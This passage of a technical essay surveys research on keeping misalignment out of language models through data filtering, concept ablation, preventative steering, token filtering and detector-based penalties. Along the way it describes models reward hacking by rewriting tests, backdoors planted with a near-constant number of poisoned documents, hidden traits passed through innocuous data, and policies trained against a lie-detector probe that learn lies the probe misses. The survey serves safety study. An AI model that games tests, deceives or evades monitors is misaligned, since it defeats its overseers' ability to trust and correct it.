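Most of the relevant experiments concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models also began to misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how much bad data this takes by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice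 and 75% for code. Gating updates with the detector from the running example would lower a bad share of 25% to about 16%, which might have been enough to keep the health model's misalignment score at zero.

However, a model can change even while its misalignment score stays at zero. The same researchers tracked an internal feature of GPT-4o that is active on text by morally questionable characters and can make the model misbehave when amplified. The feature's activity rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

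In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found misbehavior that the usual questions don't reveal. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. They then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

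| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the formatting instruction, GPT-4o | The same, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A gate with a 5% false positive rate would need a recall of about 97% to cut the share of bad examples from 90% to 20%. In GPT-4o, the same cut in the share of insecure code lowered the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

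Another of their datasets consisted of recipes in which the fish dishes, and only those, contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and never to one on a road trip. This fits the argument about imitation, because the harmless recipes did not train the model to behave well in contexts involving fish.

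For some behaviors, such as backdoors, the share of bad data may hardly matter. A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants through the training data and can later trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of examples needed to plant one stays nearly the same as models and datasets grow. If 50 examples were enough, a gate that let 56 through would fail whether the model also saw 855 good examples or 855,000. However, the experiments covered only a narrow set of backdoors, and the paper suggests that further training on clean data may eventually remove some of them.

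Reducing the model's exposure to bad examples is therefore most likely to be enough when good examples contradict them in the same situations, or when too few bad examples remain to teach the behavior.

### Removing directions during training

A gate acts on whole examples, so it can't help when every example teaches both something wanted and something unwanted. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned in general. Every training example contains insecure code, so a gate that flagged insecure code would leave the model nothing to learn from.

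Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is designed for such cases. The method, described in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), deletes chosen directions from the activations throughout training, using the same projection that ablation applies to a finished model. Later layers never receive the deleted components, so these can't affect the loss. The gradient passing back through the projection also has no component along those directions, so the model has to fit the training data in some other way. After training, the developer stops deleting the directions and runs the model normally.

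The researchers find the directions by fine-tuning a model in the ordinary way and studying what changed. One method applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. The other uses features from a sparse autoencoder. A person then reads the texts with the most extreme values on each candidate direction and chooses the directions that look undesirable. For insecure code, some of the chosen directions were active on texts about illegal activities, violence or secrets. This process doesn't require examples of the misaligned answers the developer hopes to prevent.

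With directions from PCA, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by a factor of 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also lowers misalignment, but at the same level of insecure code, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Deleting random directions or the top-ranked ones had less effect than deleting the ones the researchers chose.

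CAFT can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue that is present in every training example. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but in the training data the right pronoun always matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. In another, the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to ignore one of them. When the cue was reversed at test time, ordinary fine-tuning often failed, while CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. A gate could not have done this by choosing among the examples, because they all contained the cue.

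CAFT failed when the two questions concerned subject-verb agreement and pronouns. The researchers had trouble finding features that separated these related grammatical ideas. They also warn that a model may learn the unwanted concept through directions they didn't delete, which is the spanning problem again. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects on practical grounds that CAFT requires a person to interpret features separately for each model. CAFT had not been tested across the model families and sizes in that study, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

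Deleting a direction during training changes the activations that later layers receive and stops gradients from flowing along that direction. In a follow-up, the CAFT researchers tested each effect separately, using the PCA directions for Qwen and Mistral. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, this did not reduce misalignment, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

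One possible reason is that ablating an unwanted direction, which sets the activations' component along it to zero, can amount to adding some of that direction. If a model's activations normally lie at −3 along a direction for misbehavior, ablation moves them to 0, which is the same as adding 3. Whether ablation pushes toward or away from misbehavior depends on where the activations started, which may differ between models.

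In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the gradient along only one direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had a language-model judge score the resulting model for "evil" from 0 to 100. Using a difference-of-means direction *v* for evil, they either removed the gradient's component along *v* at every layer and token, forced that component to weaken the trait, or forced it to strengthen the trait.

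| Gradient along the "evil" direction | Evil score after training on malicious answers | After training on normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Removing the gradient's component along the direction made almost no difference. The direction clearly affects the trait, since forcing the gradient either way along it had large effects, while forcing it along a random direction did not. The model presumably learned the trait through other directions, just as deleting one column of the table leaves the others. CAFT's gradient-only version may have worked in one model because PCA had selected directions that fine-tuning was going to change. Forcing the gradient to oppose the trait isn't practical, because it made the model's text incoherent when training went beyond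 one pass through the data.

A developer can instead specify the directions in which the model may learn. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model briefly on clean examples and finds the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in those directions. This blocks unwanted directions that nobody has identified, but the trusted directions have to include everything the model needs to learn.

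A 3-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with an exploitable loophole reached the hacking regime within about 50 steps of ordinary training. Restricting updates to one trusted direction per weight matrix kept the model out of that regime for all 400 steps, while allowing five or ten directions kept it out for about 200. After two passes through the data, the restricted models scored 0.51 to 0.53 without the loophole, and the ordinary model scored zero. The study is preliminary and covers one model and one task, so it is unclear how much useful learning the restriction would block in other models or tasks.

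### Adding the unwanted direction during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, which looks like the opposite of CAFT. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, then removes the vector after training. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the parameters need to change less to fit data that shows it.

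A small example shows why the vector doesn't have to span the trait. Suppose the trait's strength, *s*, is the sum of the model's activity along five directions, and the activity along each starts at 0. The model fits the training text best at *s* = 5, with a loss of ½(5 − *s*)². Gradient descent then pushes the activity along each direction upward in proportion to 5 − *s* until *s* reaches 5.

| What the developer does with one direction during training | What the model learns | Trait after training |
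|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five directions rise to 1 | 5 |
| Deletes it | The other four rise to 1.25 | 5 |
| Adds 5 along it | No direction changes | 0 |
| Adds 7 along it | All five fall to −0.4 | −2 |

Adding 5 along one of the five directions removes the need for training to change any of them. If that direction is deleted instead, training can still make up the difference through the other four. But the added vector has to produce the trait, whereas a gate can use a detector that tracks only a correlate of it. Grant and colleagues confirmed this requirement for the added vector by trying other vectors of the same length while training on malicious answers. With a random vector, the model still acquired 98% of the evil it would have learned without any defense, and with a vector for sycophancy it acquired 95%.

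With the right vector at the same strength, the evil score after training was 33.3, compared with 91.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues also tested a case similar to the last row of the example. They continued training an already evil model on malicious answers, and its score ended up 61 points lower with steering than with ordinary training.

In the example, adding just enough of the vector to minimize the loss prevents all learning, but in the real model the defense was still weak at the strength that minimized the loss, 0.75. The score after training was 63.3 at a strength of 1, and reducing it to 2.8 took a strength of 9. Strong steering also blocked harmless learning. When every answer in the training data was in capital letters, ordinary training made the model write almost entirely in capitals, but at a strength of 2 it wrote only about half of its text that way.

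Preventative steering, which adds the vector during training, may preserve more useful learning than subtracting the vector from a finished model. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. When each method was set just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79% with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction after training. Preventative steering also had little effect on general knowledge, including when the training data was harmless.

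For their independent comparison, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Steering with an evil vector reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6% on average. But in three of the four domains it also reduced the narrow behavior the data was meant to teach.

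| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without and with steering | Bad answers in the training domain, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Losing the bad advice is good in itself, but it suggests that steering could also block narrow behaviors that a developer wants the model to learn. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and left the narrow behavior almost intact. That method needs no vector, but it needs other misaligned models to select the examples.

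Other results for hallucination have been much weaker than Chen and Arditi's. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of invented claims, and steering lowered its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) audited three models and also found that the trait stayed at 70% or above even at the highest steering strength. Both groups added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and Arditi also used different data, teaching the model true facts it hadn't seen before.

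The audit also found that a vector can affect behavior other than its target. As the strength of the hallucination vector rose from 0 to 3, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have partly reversed this. However, steering against sycophancy in Llama raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each setting had only one training run, so small changes like this one could be chance.

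Preventative steering has done worst in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math problems, and ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they trained with the evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5. The steered model had to write its own solutions, so the vector probably interfered with the examples the model learned from. A vector for the unwanted behavior itself may be less disruptive. Ward and colleagues used a reward-hacking vector as a baseline, and it reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

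## How accurate must a filter on fixed training data be?

Filtering is the simplest way to choose which examples update a model, but the developer does it only once, so every mistake is final. The number of bad examples the filter misses may matter more than their share of the dataset. For instance, some backdoors take a nearly constant number of examples to plant, regardless of the dataset's size.

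### Misses and false alarms in a million documents

Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It removes 9,800 of the harmful documents and misses 200. Since only 44% of its flags are correct, it also discards about 12,500 harmless documents. The harmful share falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the developer loses 1.3% of the harmless documents.

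This detector is far better than the one in the running case, but its precision is still below half because there are 99 harmless documents for every harmful one. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold has these effects:

| Recall | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,300 | 87% |
| 98% | 200 | 12,500 | 44% |
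| 99.5% | 50 | 43,000 | 19% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 114,000 | 8% |

Raising recall from 98% to 99.9% eliminates 190 of the 200 misses but discards about nine times as much harmless text. In a collection 100 times larger with the same share of harmful documents, a filter with 98% recall would miss 20,000 of them. Keeping the misses at 200 would require 99.98% recall.

The discarded text matters more to a developer with less data to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that, with enough compute, not filtering works best. Its experiments removed low-quality text rather than harmful text, and they concerned developers with plenty of compute and little data. Losing 114,000 documents would presumably hurt such a developer most.

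In a real collection, precision can be far below 44%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severely harmful. A second round of labeling confirmed only 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms included domain-name lookups, safety data sheets and source code. The project kept a low threshold anyway because it added commentary to flagged documents instead of discarding them. False alarms do more harm in *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject, because the model may train against harmless documents that the classifier flags.

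### Filtering biology out of a language model

The recall and precision in the million-document example come from a real keyword filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built it for *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, then narrowed the list to 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. On a test set, it caught 98.21% of the target documents, with a precision of 44.02%.

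That precision doesn't apply to ordinary web text. About 36% of the test documents were targets, and the harmless ones included thousands of web pages that the keyword list had already flagged. In the pretraining data, the list flagged 8.42% of roughly 410 million web pages. If 1% of all the pages were targets and recall was still 98%, precision was only about 12%.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of handling the documents flagged by their keyword list. One discarded them all. The other passed them to a small fine-tuned classifier, which discarded any document it assigned more than about a 1% chance of being a target and kept the rest. In the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed about 5%. With a classifier threshold of 50%, the two-stage filter would have removed 2.02%.

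They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The biology questions came from WMDP, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model scored each possible answer separately, without the other options in its prompt. Guessing gives 25% in both formats.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
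|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then two stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All three filters reduced scores on the second format to about chance, while scores on the general tests fell little or not at all. The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because the options still contained some clues.

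When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the sensitive papers, the models resisted relearning the knowledge for as many as 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged, because they had no suppressed knowledge for harmless training to bring back. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful material, just as it had undone RMU in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues.

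A model trained on filtered data can still use knowledge that someone else supplies. When the prompt included a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In their tests, models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. They think this is because precise facts appear in only a small part of the training data, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic. Reward hacking seems closer to a tendency than to a body of facts, so the biology results may overstate how well filtering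 would work against it.

Image models show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained on a dataset in which a labeler found no unsafe images still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on only safe data raised the rate to 25.3%. Unsafe images that the labeler missed could explain part of the 16.6%, but the model may also have combined harmless things it had learned into unsafe pictures.

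### How many misses are too many?

A few hundred missed documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The 200 misses in the million-document example fall between those two counts.

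Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

If stray harmful documents worked this way, filters would need higher recall as datasets grew. A filter would need 99% recall to leave at most 100 of 10,000 harmful documents, and 99.99% to leave at most 100 of a million. But the biology filter probably missed far more than 250 documents, and the models still learned little. If only 0.1% of the 410 million web pages should have been removed, a recall of 98.21% would have left about 7,300 of them in the data.

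The difference makes sense because the poisoned documents all teach one simple response to a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no clean document teaches the model to respond differently. Stray harmful documents teach many separate things, and if the filter misses a paper about one virus, that paper may not help the model answer a question about another. More complex behaviors may also need more examples. The researchers did not test whether any of the backdoors would survive ordinary safety training. In one respect, though, these figures understate the difficulty of filtering poisoned documents, because an attacker can write documents that the filter is likely to miss.

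If a filter consistently misses one kind of example, the missed examples could act more like poison. They would share a feature that the clean data lacks, and that feature could act as a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, show how clean data can contribute to this. They fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking whose prompt said that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the untrained model's rate. They then mixed in clean examples with a normal assistant prompt until the hacking examples made up 20% of the data. The rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under the normal prompt did not change.

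Their explanation is that a model trained only on the hacking examples can learn to associate the hacking with the task. The clean examples have a similar task but no hacking, so the model learns to associate hacking with the special prompt instead. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, but they show that the harm an example does can depend on the rest of the dataset. A filter that scores each document separately doesn't account for this.

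### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a long, useful document contains one harmful paragraph, a document filter either misses that paragraph or discards the useful text along with it. Small fragments left in the data can also add up. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but the model still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects such as biology. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's context, but predicting them produces no gradient, which amounts to gating one token at a time. The other version replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original.

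For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token removal was also harder to reverse. Fine-tuning the model back to normal medical performance took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU, while after document filtering it took 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

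These results came from a good but imperfect classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, although adding noise to labels that were already poor reduced its effectiveness less. Because the flips were random, the experiment does not show what happens when a classifier consistently misses one branch of medicine.

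A poor classifier can still be useful if the developer lowers its threshold. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they removed from 3% to 50%. Aggressive filters removed nearly all of the medical text and much of the rest, but larger models could learn the other subjects from what remained. At any given model size, aggressive filtering also made models worse at other subjects, but with enough scale it gave a better combination of low medical ability and high ability elsewhere. The last row of the threshold table shows the same tradeoff, which suits a developer who has data to spare.

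The labels used to train the classifier can be rough as well. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels filtered tokens only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. In another test, a small model's classifier labeled the training data for a larger classifier. The larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one at the token level, but not at the document level.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Their classifier identifies medical content, which is only a proxy for what teaches medical ability, so it may also miss influential tokens that don't look medical.

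### When the content looks harmless

Subliminal learning is the extreme case. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. Hughes reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) that violent tendencies can also pass through data with no references to violence.

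Such data contains no references to owls or violence, so a detector that looks for them flags numbers from a biased teacher no more often than numbers from an unbiased one. Its recall therefore equals its false positive rate, and filtering with it is useless at every threshold.

How often this happens depends on how the student trains. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before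 training was 8.9%.

Later work has overturned part of this account. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for full fine-tuning. But penalties that keep the parameters close to their starting values also strengthened the effect at high ranks, so it isn't specific to LoRA. More unique examples also strengthened it, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than a rank-2 add-on did. A large dataset may therefore teach a hidden trait that a small sample of it would not.

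The effect is also strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median rise in that preference among those students.

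| How student and teacher differ | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small models. Tang and colleagues also built new sequences by drawing numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each one. In Pythia these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but in four larger models from another family they kept only 5% to 36%. A statistical test on the whole dataset might therefore catch some hidden traits even though no single example looks suspicious.

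Hidden traits can pass through ordinary language too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports transfer through faithful paraphrases despite aggressive filtering, although only two of five animal preferences transferred strongly. In some other datasets of this kind, according to Feng and colleagues, judges could often find subtle traces of the preference in the data, so a better content filter might have helped. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can also transfer. A student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

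In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own text, but a hidden preference can still reach it through a judge's scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this under narrow conditions. The researchers detected no transfer when they used different data to give the judge the same preference or built the judge on a different model.

Since the content of the data reveals so little, a developer could filter by source instead, and avoid training a model on the outputs of a closely related model whose behavior is in doubt. The developer could also examine how the data changes the model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing the parameter updates from many datasets. If the datasets all carry the same trait but have unrelated tasks, averaging the updates mostly cancels the effects of the tasks and leaves the effect of the trait.

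Selecting which data to train on can even give a model a preference that the data doesn't contain. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with lists of uniformly random numbers that no teacher had written. They estimated how each number would affect a model's favorite animal, then masked some numbers from the loss, such as those that pushed against elephants. Models trained on the rest changed their stated favorites. The work is preliminary, and the researchers deliberately chose which numbers to mask, using each model's own gradients. An ordinary filter's mistakes are much less likely to favor one preference so consistently, but the result means that discarding harmless data can still change a model's behavior.

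## How accurate must a detector be to serve as a penalty?

A filter removes the examples a detector flags before the model learns from them. With a penalty, the model still trains on those examples but learns to avoid the behavior in them, so a penalty can reduce misbehavior the model already shows. But the model can also raise its reward by misbehaving in ways the detector doesn't flag, so the detector's misses matter more than they do with a fixed dataset.

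### Reward penalties and loss penalties

A reward penalty uses only the verdict, and the training algorithm treats *r* − *λm* like any other reward. In the simplest case, a rollout *y* contributes the update

*A* × ∇ log *π*(*y*),

where *A* is the rollout's advantage, *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes *y*, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The verdict changes *A*, but no gradient passes through the detector, which can therefore be a keyword rule, a language-model judge or even a person. Like a gate, a reward penalty acts on everything the rollout would teach. A gate can only set the update to zero, though, while a penalty can reverse it.

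A loss penalty needs a differentiable detector, such as a probe on the model's own activations. The developer adds *λs* to the loss, where *s* is the probe's score, and the training algorithm computes how each parameter affects *s*. For a linear probe with *s* = *w·h*, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation *h* is *w*, so every update pushes the activations against the probe's direction. This feedback is far more detailed than one number per rollout, but lowering the score reduces the behavior only if the model uses *w* to produce it. A loss penalty therefore has the same weakness as ablation, while a reward penalty can work with a detector that tracks only a correlate of the behavior, as long as the correlation holds.

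Developers can also put a probe's score into the reward. In an early case from 2024, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by adding a linear probe for it to a setup that picks the best of several answers (described in Cundy and Gleave, 2025, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*). But picking among a few answers puts much less pressure on a probe than reinforcement learning does. For example, reinforcement learning on Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe raised the score but made the model less accurate.

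### When does misbehavior stop paying?

Suppose that misbehaving earns *g* more than behaving well, and that a flag costs *L*. If the detector has recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, misbehavior loses *RL* to the penalty on average and good behavior loses *FL*. Misbehavior stops paying when

*L*(*R* − *F*) > *g*.

For the detector in the running case, *R* − *F* is 0.44 − 0.05 = 0.39, so *L* must be more than about 2.6*g*. The other two thresholds give different tradeoffs.

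| False positive rate | Recall | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost to a good example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5.3*g* | 0.05*g* |
| 5% | 44% | 2.6*g* | 0.13*g* |
| 20% | 74% | 1.9*g* | 0.37*g* |

By this arithmetic, even a poor detector works if the penalty is large and recall is higher than the false positive rate. The strictest threshold penalizes good behavior the least but needs the largest penalty, much as an offense that the police rarely catch needs a heavy fine to deter it. The condition doesn't depend on precision, so it doesn't matter how common the misbehavior is.

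The gain *g* depends on how well the model does without cheating. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a hack earns a reward of 3.5, and an honest attempt earns 3.5 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails. If the model solves a problem with probability *q*, then *g* = 3(1 − *q*). With a penalty of 3.0, the running detector deters hacking only on problems that the model can solve more than 61% of the time. Deterring hacking on a problem the model can never solve would require a penalty above 7.7.

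In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same rewards and a similar loophole, initially without a penalty. On medium and hard problems, both models tried to rewrite the tests, failed, went back to honest attempts for a while and then learned to hack successfully. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing honest solutions, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still ended up hacking. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over. A penalty large enough for easy problems may therefore be too small for hard ones.

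GRPO makes deterrence harder because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one rollout in a group of four hacks and the other three fail honestly, all with the same reward. The hack's advantage is +1.73 if its reward is higher than theirs and −1.73 if it is lower, regardless of the size of the gap. If the penalty is below 3.0, a flagged hack still has the highest reward, so its advantage stays at +1.73. At exactly 3.0, all four rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. Above 3.0, the hack's advantage is −1.73, and raising the penalty further doesn't change it.

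If we ignore false alarms, the hack's average advantage with a penalty above 3.0 is 1.73 × (1 − 2*R*), which is positive whenever recall is below 50%. For the running detector it is +0.2, so training reinforces hacking in such groups no matter how large the penalty is. False alarms change this value slightly, but it stays positive. If the algorithm subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the original condition applies.

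### Why average recall misleads

The deterrence condition treats all misbehavior as equally likely to be caught. If the detector's recall differs between forms of the behavior, the condition has to hold for each one separately, and the form with the lowest recall decides the matter:

*L*(*R*ₘᵢₙ − *F*) > *g*.

Suppose the running detector catches 78% of one form and 10% of another, equally common form, so its overall recall is 44%. A penalty of 3*g* would deter both forms if the detector caught 44% of each, since 3 × 0.39 = 1.17, but here it deters only the first. A model that uses only the second form keeps 0.85*g* of its gain. Deterring that form takes a penalty of more than 20*g*, and at that level false alarms subtract at least as much from the average good example as misbehavior gains. If the detector catches no more than 5% of some form, which is its false alarm rate, no penalty deters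 that form.

Training against a detector can produce behavior that the detector misses, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily help. When every rollout in a GRPO group is a hack with the same reward before the penalty, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the penalty, and the update favors the unflagged hacks over the flagged ones.

### Training against a lie detector

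Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows how misleading average recall can be. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, built a dataset of about 65,000 exchanges, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. According to the system prompt in one exchange, an app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

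Cundy and Gleave assumed that careful labelers are expensive and that cheap ones prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. They used careful labels for 5% of the data to train a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For the rest of the data, a careful labeler checked every answer the probe flagged. An uncaught lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. They used these values to simulate labelers' choices between answers and trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then trained the policy against the reward model with GRPO, so the probe affected the policy only through the labels.

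In the deterrence condition, *g* is 1 and *L* is 3. False alarms don't reduce the reward for honest answers, because the careful labeler corrects them. Lying should therefore stop being advantageous once recall is above one third. In practice, recall had to be much higher. When it fell below about 70%, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply, to over 85%.

The trained policy lied in 8% of its answers when the detector's recall was 95%, and in 93% when recall was 57%. The original Llama lied 22% of the time, so training with the better detector made it more honest and training with the worse one made it much less honest. At 57% recall, the average lie in the dataset was worth about 0.3, compared with 1 for a truthful answer, and the simulated labelers preferred the truth in most pairs. But uncaught lies were still worth 2, and nearly all of the trained policy's lies scored below the detector's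 threshold.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.993, the usual measure of a detector, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught only 50% to 70% of the lies. To catch more than 99%, it needed a false positive rate above 10%. A developer who chose a strict threshold to reduce the number of careful labels needed would have trained a deceptive model despite the probe's near-perfect AUROC. The detector in the running example, with a recall of 44%, would be well below the 70% mark.

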